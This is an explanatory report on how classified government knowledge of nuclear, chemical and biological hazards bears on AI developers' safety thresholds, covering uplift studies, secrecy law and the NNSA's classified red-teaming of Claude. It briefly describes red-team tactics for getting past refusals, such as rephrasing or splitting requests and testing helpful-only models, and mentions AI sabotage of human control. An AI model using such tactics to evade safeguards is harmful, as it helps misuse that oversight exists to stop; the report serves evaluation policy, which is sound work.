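# Classified government knowledge of nuclear, chemical and biological hazards as a check on AI developers' safety thresholds

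## Capability thresholds and the two kinds of knowledge they need

A handful of companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Before releasing a new one, they test whether it could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction or do harm on a similar scale. Several have written down capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of model ability at which the developer should strengthen its safeguards, delay the release or restrict who can use the model. The companies set most of these thresholds themselves, which makes some sense because nobody knows the models better. But for some hazards, above all nuclear weapons, the most important facts are in government files that the companies are not allowed to read.

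Suppose a developer tests a new model that is good at physics. The tester asks about reactors, then about subjects closer to weapons, and gets fluent answers. Much of the information is in any university library. To decide whether the model gives dangerous help, the tester would have to know whether any of the answers would save a weapons program significant work, and the people who know that are legally required to keep it secret. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has written that the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes these risks hard to evaluate "for a private company acting alone".

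### Who writes the thresholds

Developers publish their thresholds in documents usually called safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), the industry body of the frontier developers, these frameworks typically use two kinds of threshold. The first, an "enabling capability threshold", marks abilities that could make extreme harm possible if the company released the model without further safeguards. Once a model has such an ability, the second determines whether the company may go on training or deploying it.

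A company could instead base its thresholds on risk itself, measured as the likelihood and severity of harm, but Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) notes that these are hard to estimate reliably. It could also use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but only loosely connected to danger. Capability thresholds are a middle option and have become the most common type, though Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that capabilities are "an indirect proxy for risk". How good the proxy is depends on whether the person who chose it understood how a capability leads to harm.

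The current wording shows how much this leaves to judgment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. A model reaches a higher threshold, for novel weapons, if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The other two thresholds cover the automation of research and AI systems that might sabotage human control. None of the four is specifically about nuclear weapons.

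OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of capability, one of which is biological and chemical. According to the wording quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model counts as "High" in that category if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. The baseline is a novice with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The Frontier Model Forum sees developers converging on a similar threshold for biology, based on how much a model helps non-experts.

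The companies also decide whether their models have reached the thresholds. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry while saying that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the definition. More recently, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, the level above High, in a later model. Both decisions were cautious, but OpenAI had written the definitions, chosen the tests and interpreted the results itself.

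GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic's own policy, however, says that third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and whether the arguments are good enough.

### What the tests measure

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, or of what it will do when asked. The simplest kind is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that testers put to many models. The company Scale AI built the DualChem benchmark with CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing center. DualChem has 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and harmful uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that about 30 frontier models generally got half of them right, and the best about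 67%. The models answered most of the questions they identified as potentially dangerous.

A score like that measures what information a model can provide and how readily it provides it, but not the model's uplift. Uplift is how much a model raises a person's chance of causing a harm, compared with the tools already available. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how to measure it for a biological attack. Novices carry out a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and the testers compare the two groups' success rates. As a hypothetical example, if 10% succeed without the model and 25% with it, the uplift is 15 percentage points.

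The result depends heavily on the baseline. The same new model will look less dangerous when the comparison is a novice with last year's chatbot, a much stronger baseline than a novice with a search engine. OpenAI fixes its baseline at 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best models of 2023. Methods are also unsettled. In November 2026 CAISI released draft practices for uplift studies, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI, is taking comments on the draft until February 22, 2027.

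In red-teaming, experts try to make the system produce harmful results by any route they can find, such as rephrasing a refused request, splitting it into innocent-looking parts, or following up on a partial answer. A good red team can find problems that no fixed list of questions would have covered, but its findings depend a good deal on who is on it.

All of these methods can also miss an ability the model has. A model may fail a task because the tester phrased it badly, gave it no tools, or left in place the training that makes it refuse. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, and the mistake is discovered only when a more patient user gets further than the testers did.

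### Model knowledge and hazard knowledge

A threshold decision draws on two kinds of knowledge, usually held by different people. Model knowledge covers what a model can do, how its developer trained it, and how to bring out its full ability. Hazard knowledge covers how people cause a harm in practice, which steps are hardest, and who is trying to cause it.

Knowing what a model can do is not enough without knowing which steps towards a harm are hardest. Suppose a harm takes three steps, and a novice has a 90% chance of managing each of the first two and a 2% chance of managing the last. The novice's chance of completing all three is about 1.6%. A model that raises one of the easy steps to 99% increases that total to about 1.8%, while a model that raises the hard step to 20% increases it to about 16%. These numbers are made up, and the chances for real steps do not multiply so neatly, but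 help matters most at a bottleneck step, where most attempts fail. A developer who does not know which step is the bottleneck could test both models only on the easy steps, judge the second slightly less capable, and release it even though it adds far more risk.

A tester without hazard knowledge may also overestimate the danger of answers that any textbook contains. The developer then blocks chemistry students from getting those answers without improving safety.

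Hazard knowledge alone is not enough either. A weapons scientist who has never worked with language models may ask a few direct questions, get refusals and conclude that the model is harmless. The developer's staff know what the model does when someone removes the refusals or lets it work on a problem for hours.

The two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate in elicitation. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, prescribed how much computing power testers should use for elicitation. In October 2024 the company replaced that figure with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from potential adversaries. The new standard is better, but to apply it testers have to know who the adversaries are and what resources they have, and intelligence agencies hold the best information on some of them.

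Scale and the government divided the work on DualChem along these lines. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the company brought skill in building evaluations and the government brought expertise in the risks. The government also chose chemistry as the subject.

### Why dependence on the developer is a problem

In most discussions of AI regulation, the company knows more than the regulator, and the worry is that this will lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry comes to dominate the agency that oversees it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist George Stigler, who held that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry". Capture does not require bribery. An agency that has to ask the company what a model can do, which tests are informative and what result would be worrying has no independent way to check the answers, and over time it may come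 to share the company's view. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) considers this information asymmetry likely in frontier AI, because developers have more information and get it earlier, and because some of their knowledge is tacit and would be hard to pass on even under disclosure rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that too little expertise in government raises the risk that the asymmetry leads to capture. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) accepts that developers should do much of the work of finding safe practices, and argues that regulators should therefore build up their own expertise. These arguments rest on incentives and on other industries, so they give a reason to expect capture in AI but are weaker evidence than documented cases would be.

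The expertise at issue in that debate is mostly in AI. With nuclear weapons, the state also has an advantage over the company, because it knows things about the hazard that the company cannot find out. How the state can use this advantage depends on the rules that keep the knowledge secret.

### How the secrecy works

The United States classifies most of its national security secrets at three levels under Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009. Officials mark information Confidential if its release could damage national security, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be "exceptionally grave". Britain uses similar levels, called Official, Secret and Top Secret.

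Seeing classified information requires a clearance, which is official permission given after a background investigation. A clearance sets the highest level of information a person may see, but the person must also need the particular information for their work, a requirement called need to know. An engineer at an AI company could therefore hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to read about weapon design. An engineer who did learn something relevant could not share it with colleagues who lack clearance, who might include the executives who decide on the release.

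Nuclear weapons information falls under a separate, older regime. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy, except for data the government has declassified or removed from the category. Ordinary classification requires an official's decision and covers information that the government owns, produces or controls. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, without any such decision and whoever produces it, and people often call it "born secret".

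An AI developer can test its model's chemistry by hiring chemists to write questions and an answer key. If it hired physicists to do the same for nuclear weapon design, a correct answer key could itself be Restricted Data, at least on a plain reading of the statute, and so could a correct answer from the model. Much of biology, by contrast, is published in open journals, so a company can do much of this testing with scientists who have never held a clearance.

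### The government bodies involved

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, has tested Claude models since April 2024, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and took the official name CAISSI in 2026. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says it leads "unclassified evaluations" of cyber, biological and chemical risks and coordinates with the departments and intelligence agencies that hold the classified information. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has a center for AI security that co-wrote NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The NSA also has a role in a classified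 threshold for cyber capability. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models for the British government on a budget about eight times CAISI's $10 million a year, according to figures in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

These agencies' knowledge may not change who controls the thresholds, so the first thing to establish is whether it does. An agency that knows the bottleneck steps can contradict a company's interpretation of its own test, which a regulator that depends on the company cannot easily do. But the agency may only answer the company's questions, while the company still words the threshold and decides whether to release the model.

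Secrecy also makes outside review harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", but outsiders must rely mostly on such faith when the evidence is classified. Secrecy can extend to testing procedures too. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

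Classified expertise does not exist for every hazard or in every country. Governments have studied nuclear weapons in secret for some eighty years, but no agency has a comparable archive on AI systems that sabotage their overseers. Most countries also have no weapons laboratory to consult about nuclear, chemical or biological hazards.

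## What governments know about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons that developers do not

Governments keep at least three kinds of secrets about these weapons. Design secrets cover how a weapon works and how to produce its materials. Program records include what a state's own scientists tried, what failed and how long they took to find out. Threat intelligence covers who else is trying to get a weapon now, what they have and where they are stuck.

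Design secrets, weapons program records and threat intelligence would all be useful to an AI tester. Without design secrets, a tester would struggle to distinguish a correct answer from a fluent wrong one. Program records are probably the best evidence on bottleneck steps, because scientists seldom publish their failures. Threat intelligence can help testers judge whom a model might help. How much of this information a developer could find without the government varies considerably by hazard.

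| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Basic physics public, working detail secret by law | Largely in the open literature | Largely in the open literature |
| Program records | Extensive, mostly secret | Extensive, partly secret | Old weapons programs and current defensive work, partly secret |
| Threat intelligence | Secret | Secret | Secret |
| Skill outside government | Little | Chemical and drug companies, universities | Universities, biotechnology companies |

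### The born-secret rule

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act because nuclear weapons seemed uniquely destructive, enough to justify extraordinary measures to slow their spread, according to the Department of Energy booklet *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*. Many leading academic scientists had worked in secret on the wartime Manhattan Project, and *Security Classification of Information* suggests that this experience made peacetime controls on science seem less strange to them than they would have before the war.

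The department applies the Act through rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). Officials presume that new information within the definition of Restricted Data is secret until the department's director of classification decides. But if a company or anyone else produces the information without a government contract, only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy can classify it, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice of the decision. Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, describe a stronger "born secret" doctrine, under which the information is Restricted Data from the start even if an undergraduate works it out alone. The statute and the rules are not fully consistent, and a company whose model produced something sensitive could not be sure of its legal position until the Secretary acted.

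Much of the subject is still public. Under the rules, basic physics, chemistry and engineering are presumed public, as are the ordinary properties of uranium and plutonium, the general effects of nuclear weapons, most civilian reactor technology, and general descriptions of how nuclear material is produced. Detailed weapon designs are presumed secret, as are the behavior of materials under the conditions of a nuclear explosion and "details of the critical steps or components" in producing nuclear material. So a student can learn from ordinary textbooks why a bomb works, but secrecy starts roughly where general understanding turns into a working design.

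When new information comes up, the director of classification considers, among other things, whether it is already widely known, whether it would significantly assist an adversary, and whether it would help terrorists. These questions are close to the ones a developer has about uplift. The department has recorded such decisions in classification guides, and even the unclassified guides go only to people with a need to know.

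### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for a magazine called The Progressive. He had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees but had no access to secret documents. On February 27 the magazine sent the article to the department and asked it to verify the technical accuracy. Two days later the department's lawyer telephoned to say that the article contained Restricted Data. Officials offered to help rewrite those parts, the magazine refused, and the government sued.

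The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin heard the case as *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same facts in public sources. The government replied that bringing certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. Judge Robert Warren accepted that some of the material was public but found that some vital concepts were not. He also gave weight to the skill needed to pick out the relevant facts and ask the right questions. He mentioned the physicist G. I. Taylor, who had calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a magazine photograph. In late March he issued a preliminary injunction against publication.

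Warren thought the article could save a medium-sized country time, as "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not consider it a recipe. A hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of talented scientists, and he wrote that nobody builds one in a basement. To show how the article could save time, he cited a French team in the late 1930s that left an elementary idea out of its equations, an oversight that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. In current terms, this is a finding about uplift, measured by the time a state saves rather than by a novice's chance of success.

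No higher court ruled on the question. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1, 1979. According to The Progressive, the government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article as its November cover story. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, believes that Warren's opinion still guides judges in classification cases, while Zhang and Henderson note that it is not binding. It is one trial judge's preliminary ruling, made within weeks and based on affidavits, and a developer's lawyers could not safely rely on it or ignore it.

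### Testing a model without the answer key

An AI company can write difficult questions from unclassified information and get a reasonable measure of its model's physics, but it cannot check the model's answers about anything classified. A retired weapons designer would know whether those answers were right but is not allowed to mark them. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming the accuracy of suspected secrets in the open literature, or adding to them, because a comment alone can do damage. Information also stays legally classified after it leaks. The company could ask the Energy Department whether the answers are correct, but when The Progressive did much the same with a draft article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979, the government sued to block publication.

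The criminal law is a less certain obstacle. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Someone who only has "reason to believe" that the data will be used in that way faces up to ten years. A company that wrote a test, locked it away and showed it only to the NNSA would seem to have neither the intent nor the belief. But it would be creating material that it might have no right to hold, on unapproved computers, and it could not safely give the test to an outside evaluator or know whether its own answer key was right. A company therefore needs the government to hold the answer key for a realistic nuclear test. Anthropic and the NNSA faced the same constraint when they built a filter for nuclear conversations, because Anthropic could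 not see everything the agency knew.

A model might work out a secret by itself from public sources, much as Morland did. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives a user instructions for a bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data. They think a court could infer the developer's "reason to believe" from its own published warnings about nuclear risk. If that is right, the law gives companies a reason to say less about the danger. They also distinguish models that a company runs on its own servers, where it can filter the answers, from open-weight models, which anyone can download. If someone could retrieve nuclear secrets from an open model's weights, the weights themselves might be born secret, and the developer could not take them back after release.

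This argument relies on an imperfect analogy. The editors of The Progressive knew exactly what they were going to print, whereas a developer does not know what its model will write or to whom. A general warning that models may become dangerous is also not the same as a belief that particular data will be used to injure the country. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and guidance on how to test for them. They point out that private conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but smaller developers will need a process they can find.

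Outsiders have been able to test AI models on some military information that is controlled but not classified. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes an exercise by the Law Reform Institute, which worked with an expert who had previously analyzed for the State Department which items fell under its arms export rules. Because the information was not classified, a former official could lawfully assess the models' answers, which a former bomb designer could not do for answers about bomb design. They asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions, without trying to get around refusals. Every model produced information that would probably count as controlled technical data for at least one category of defense article. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, so the exercise is better evidence that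 models give out controlled information than that the information is useful.

### Guarding the material instead

In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum held a series of workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. According to the Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), the experts said at the outset that progress on nuclear risk was difficult without extensive nuclear expertise and access to highly classified information. The paper therefore looks "upstream" of weapons development, at the physical and cyber security of civilian nuclear facilities and materials. The experts worried most about the theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that releases radiation. They identified three ways AI might help attackers: piecing together a facility's weak points from scattered public data, planning an attack, and deceiving staff.

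A good argument supports this move. The Forum holds that a malicious actor's main bottleneck is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that knowledge matters less. If so, a model that explained weapon design perfectly would add little risk as long as the material stayed locked up, and money would do more good spent on guards and network security than on testing models. The idea is old. John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a bomb on paper from public information in 1976, said he did it to show that plutonium needed stronger safeguards.

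The move was meant to avoid the problem of secrecy but does not remove it. The Forum acknowledges in the same paper that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and threat scenarios at nuclear facilities is itself sensitive or classified. Without it, the Forum says, developers will find it hard to understand the routes to harm, design tests or set meaningful thresholds. These secrets may be somewhat easier to work with than the earlier ones. The Forum thinks nuclear security experts can describe credible threats to developers without revealing sensitive details, and it hopes to design tests that use no classified information.

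It also changes the question to whether a model could help someone steal nuclear material, which is mostly a question about thieves and saboteurs. A government that runs its own reactors or enrichment plants doesn't need to steal material, and may lose the most time to the blind alleys that worried Judge Warren. The workshops deliberately left out that case because their subject was civilian nuclear security. The claim that material matters more than knowledge is probably right for terrorists, and the affidavits about industrial capacity in the Progressive case support it, but it depends partly on judgments about weapon design that only people with clearances can check. The Forum represents the developers, who would have less to do if the answer were better physical security, so it would be worth asking the weapons laboratories whether they agree.

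If the Forum is right about terrorists, a specifically nuclear threshold may not be the most useful one for them. The abilities on the Forum's list would help just as much in attacking a dam or a power grid, and a general threshold for attacks on critical infrastructure would cover those abilities.

### Chemical weapons

*U.S. to evaluate upcoming models* reported in May 2026 that NIST's pre-release tests of frontier models would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Nuclear weapons were not included, perhaps partly because the law treats them differently. Chemistry has no equivalent of the "born secret" rule, which classifies nuclear weapons information from the moment it is created, so a company can write its own chemical weapons test and hold the correct answers.

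Governments still know things about chemical weapons that companies do not. The United States and the Soviet Union built up large stockpiles during the Cold War. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires members to destroy such stocks but lets them keep small quantities for protective research. Defense laboratories such as Britain's Porton Down use these to test masks, detectors and treatments. The knowledge that governments retain is mainly practical. It comes from records of production, storage and use on a scale that no university would attempt, and from staff who still handle the substances.

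Much of the rest is public. *It's time we took chem out of chem bio* notes that data on toxicity and volatility are available in structured databases. Industry also creates hazard knowledge, sometimes by accident. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) cites earlier work in which AI systems built to design medicines could be redirected towards toxic molecules. Academic researchers have built their own tests of models without government help, including ChemSafetyBench, which has more than 30,000 items. *SciHazard* (2026) criticizes such benchmarks for testing recall of facts rather than realistic misuse.

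The chemist makes a similar complaint. Knowing that a compound is toxic is very different from being able to plan its synthesis, work out why a reaction failed, or scale the process up. Some of that skill is tacit. People learn it by doing and find it hard to write down, like the sense that a mixture "doesn't look right". Scale matters more than in biology because a chemical does not reproduce, so the amount someone makes and releases limits the harm. The chemist also has a concern unrelated to secrecy, which is who designs the tests. If the people behind "chem-bio" evaluations come overwhelmingly from biology, they may miss dangers specific to chemistry. A developer in that position could fix much of the problem by hiring chemists.

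According to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026), government experts informed the scope of DualChem, a chemistry benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI, and the classification of its questions. Scale AI and CAISI had signed a research agreement in February 2025. Chemists, most with advanced degrees, wrote the 600 questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level expertise reviewed them. The questions cover designing, making and purifying molecules and checking the result, and they avoid openly malicious requests.

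Scale also found that people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use tasks by themselves and about 48% with a language model, a substantial uplift for people who already had some training. It is unknown how much of this test gain would carry over to a laboratory. When the models rated how dangerous dual-use questions were, their ratings agreed only weakly with the experts'.

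In this partnership the government relied on outside expertise more than it provided its own. Its experts helped decide what to ask, and private chemists supplied the content. Scale kept the questions from circulating because models "overfit" to widely available tests, meaning they learn the test, its head of policy, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop. He also said that Scale could build similar benchmarks in any domain the government cared about, and that policy decisions should remain with the government. Those decisions require someone to judge whether a model that scores 48% on questions about general laboratory work could bring a person any closer to a weapon. The records of the old programs might be more useful for that judgment than another 600 questions.

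### Biological weapons

Governments have even less of an advantage in biology. The people who know most about how viruses and bacteria behave generally work at universities, hospitals and biotechnology companies, and they publish what they find. Governments recruit from the same laboratories as other employers. The methods that most worry biosecurity experts are also often newer than the old weapons programs.

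Outsiders have produced a good deal of the evidence on AI and biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together modeled a virology workflow. The workflow was completed by 5.2% of those with language models and 6.6% of those with only the internet, or about four people and five people. With so few completions, the trial could have missed any effect that wasn't large, and the models are now more than a year old. A study summarized by Scale Labs found that on written tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with language models outperformed both novices with only the internet and experts. Together, these results suggest that the bottleneck in mid-2025 was hands-on work, which written tests don't measure.

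Written tests are also becoming less informative. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, found that many benchmark tasks no longer tell testers anything new. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are thought to matter for real-world risk. Governments can use their knowledge of the hazards to help judge whether those tasks do matter.

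Some of what governments know about biological weapons comes from old weapons programs. The United States ended its offensive program in 1969, while the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly continued a very large one. Both programs dealt with problems that academic scientists have no reason to study, such as producing and storing an agent in quantity. Newer knowledge comes from biodefense laboratories, which do what officials call threat characterization. Their scientists test how dangerous an agent would be under realistic conditions, for example how long it survives outside the laboratory and whether existing drugs and detectors work against it. Some of the results are classified because they would be as useful to an attacker as to a defender. University groups could in principle do some of these experiments, but few have the facilities, and fewer would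 get permission.

With such results, a biodefense scientist could tell a developer that a step that looks difficult on paper is easy in practice, or the reverse. These corrections are useful, but the developer can understand most of the biological hazard without help, whereas it lacks important information about the nuclear hazard.

The Frontier Model Forum observes that nuclear security benefits from physical barriers that biosecurity lacks. Knowledge alone therefore helps a terrorist least with nuclear weapons, the hazard about which the government has the most classified knowledge. The government has less classified knowledge about biology, where know-how may matter more.

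### Who is trying

Threat intelligence is the only kind of secret that gives governments a large advantage over developers on all three hazards. Nuclear threat intelligence has its own legal category, Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information. The Energy Department and the Director of National Intelligence can jointly move information about foreign nuclear programs, including those of non-state groups, from Restricted Data into this category when intelligence work requires it. Agencies then protect it in much the same way as ordinary classified information. Intelligence on chemical and biological weapons falls under the ordinary classification rules from the start.

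Developers write their thresholds around imagined attackers, such as someone with an undergraduate science degree or a well-funded team. Intelligence agencies may know whether such attackers exist, what equipment they have bought and which step they have failed at. If every group an agency had followed over twenty years had failed at the same step, a developer would want to test first whether its model helps with that step. But the agency may be unable to name the step, because even a hint about where a group is stuck can reveal who has been watching it.

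Intelligence about weapons programs and intentions is also the least reliable of the three kinds of knowledge. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the Soviet biological program until defectors described it around 1990. In 2002 American intelligence wrongly judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. Classified physical measurements are probably as good now as when they were made, but a judgment about a group's intentions can be wrong from the start or out of date within months. A developer that receives a warning without the evidence behind it has little way to tell whether the warning is sound.

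## How a classified test of an AI model is run

The NNSA's work with Anthropic is the best-documented case of a government using nuclear secrets to test a commercial AI model, but the questions, the number of testers and the results are all secret. The outline of the procedure is public, and much of the rest follows from the secrecy rules.

### Bringing the model to the secrets

Nuclear weapons information can't go on an AI company's ordinary servers, so a copy of the model has to go on the government's servers. The NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. Anthropic told Axios that it believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The company prepared Claude for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, which runs data centers for classified work that are not connected to the public internet.

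A weapons scientist could not lawfully type a question containing Restricted Data into the public version of Claude, because the question would travel to a company's computers. In a classified cloud approved for such data, the scientist can ask that question and then ask whatever a weapon designer would want to know next. The conversations stay in that cloud, where the NNSA can read all of them but Anthropic cannot read any. The NNSA knows little about how the model was trained beyond what Anthropic tells it.

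It is not public whether the NNSA received the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or only a way to send it questions. With the weights, the agency's staff could retrain the model to stop refusing requests, or give it extra material and see how much more it could do. Without the weights, the staff depend on the version the company supplies.

The first models the NNSA tested were already on the market. Anthropic had released Claude 3 Sonnet, the middle of three sizes and less capable than Claude 3 Opus, in March 2024. The pilot program ran until February 2025 and also covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024. The NNSA's findings could therefore shape safeguards and later models, but they came too late to delay either release.

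### What the testers do

Anthropic says NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming before the two organizations began building safeguards together. A tester would probably start with questions any physics student might ask and then move towards classified topics. The tester has to judge whether each answer is correct, whether it is already public, and whether it would help at a bottleneck step. A convincing mistake about a critical step could delay a weapons program by months, so a model that is confidently wrong there may be less dangerous than one that answers "I don't know".

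Refusals can hide what a model knows, so developers also make "helpful-only" versions, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. It is not public whether Anthropic gave the NNSA such a model. Ideally the agency would test both versions, because the difference in results shows how much the model's safety depends on refusals that a determined user might get around.

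### What the company hears back

The NNSA cannot freely share the transcripts with Anthropic. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic wrote that it ran no nuclear evaluations itself and that the NNSA gave it only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect sensitive information.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a scale for chemistry and biology on which experts rate a model's uplift from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights that few experts could provide). Suppose the NNSA used a similar scale and reported a 3 for some broad topic. Anthropic would know that it had a problem and roughly how serious it was, but not which answers had caused it. It could make the model more cautious about the whole topic, which would make it somewhat less useful to reactor engineers,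 and send the new version back to see whether the score had fallen.

The most detailed result Anthropic has described is a list of risk indicators, which the NNSA wrote at a classification level the company was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for nuclear conversations. The NNSA's access was also restricted, because Anthropic had to protect its users' data. The agency could not just read real conversations to find out how people ask about nuclear weapons, so its scientists, who know how a weapons program works, have to guess how someone who wanted one would talk to a chatbot.

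In October 2025, Anthropic told the magazine WIRED that the NNSA had gone on to test successive Claude models in its secure cloud and send feedback. Testers need to repeat the test because a good result for one model is weak evidence about a stronger one, but it is hard to keep up with new releases. The pilot took about ten months, and public accounts of it name two models. In 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, then Claude Opus 5, then Mythos 5.1 on September 1. At the pilot's pace, a team would still have been testing the first when the third came out. A computer could run a fixed set of classified questions in a day, which is quick enough to do before every release, but this would miss the problems that experts find only by following up on odd answers.

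### Where the test can go wrong

Weapons scientists may be poor at elicitation, and Anthropic's own chemistry and biology tests suggest that this is a serious problem. When chemists red-teamed Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model gave more capable help to people with more expertise and more skill in elicitation. Experts can also disagree widely about the same model. Two chemistry experts rated the uplift from Mythos 5.1 as comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, while a third rated it 0. Their choice of scenarios may explain some of that gap, but an agency that relied on the third expert would have reported that the model was harmless.

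Anthropic usually has domain experts work with people who specialize in language models. In one exercise with Mythos 5, six biologists each worked with such a specialist on a plan to protect crops against an engineered pathogen. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. No biologists worked alone with the model for comparison, so the exercise doesn't show how much the specialists contributed. A nuclear version would need language-model specialists with the right clearances and a need to know about weapon design, and probably few people qualify.

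Anthropic reports from its work with CAISI and UK AISI that government red teams were more effective when it gave them deeper access to its systems. A developer can also help more when its engineers can look at a failed attempt and suggest a better one, but they usually can't see the attempts in a classified test.

A second difficulty is that the model in the secure cloud may differ from the one the public uses. This happens even within one company. Anthropic's red team worked with an earlier, helpful-only version of Mythos 5, and the company did not directly compare it with the final model, though it expected their dangerous abilities to be similar. The helpful-only version also refused or underperformed on a small share of biology tasks, despite its training.

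Isolation probably widens the gap. Anthropic's testers generally gave the model web search and research tools, which a real user would have. A model on a network without internet access has neither unless the agency builds a substitute, so it may look less capable than the public version, particularly on tasks that mostly involve finding and combining scattered facts.

The last difficulty is reporting a dangerous finding without revealing a secret. Suppose Claude gives five different values for some quantity in a weapon design, and a scientist sees that one of them is right. If the NNSA tells Anthropic which one, it has confirmed a secret. If it says only that something in the area is worrying, Anthropic may suppress the wrong answers or block far too much, and the people deciding whether to release the model could not examine the basis for the warning. The list of indicators shows that the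 NNSA can sometimes reword a secret finding so that a company can use it, but the list came only after a year of testing.

### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, thinks the tests may show very little. She is the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the AI industry. According to the institute's summary of her comments to WIRED, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help anyone build a nuclear weapon as "a magic trick and security theater".

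She starts from the view that a language model is only as good as its training data. If Claude never saw nuclear secrets, it had none to reveal. NNSA testers who failed to get anything dangerous out of it would have learned that the data was missing, but would have no evidence that their questions were comprehensive. A filter based on those questions might then miss a great deal.

Anthropic disagreed. It told WIRED that much of its safety work is building systems for future risks, and that working with the NNSA lets it assess risks and create safeguards against misuse.

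Khlaaf is right that a clean result could mean either a weak model or weak questions, and outsiders can't tell which explains the NNSA's result. Anthropic's reply gives a good reason to start early, but it doesn't answer this point, because a filter meant for future models depends even more on thorough questioning today.

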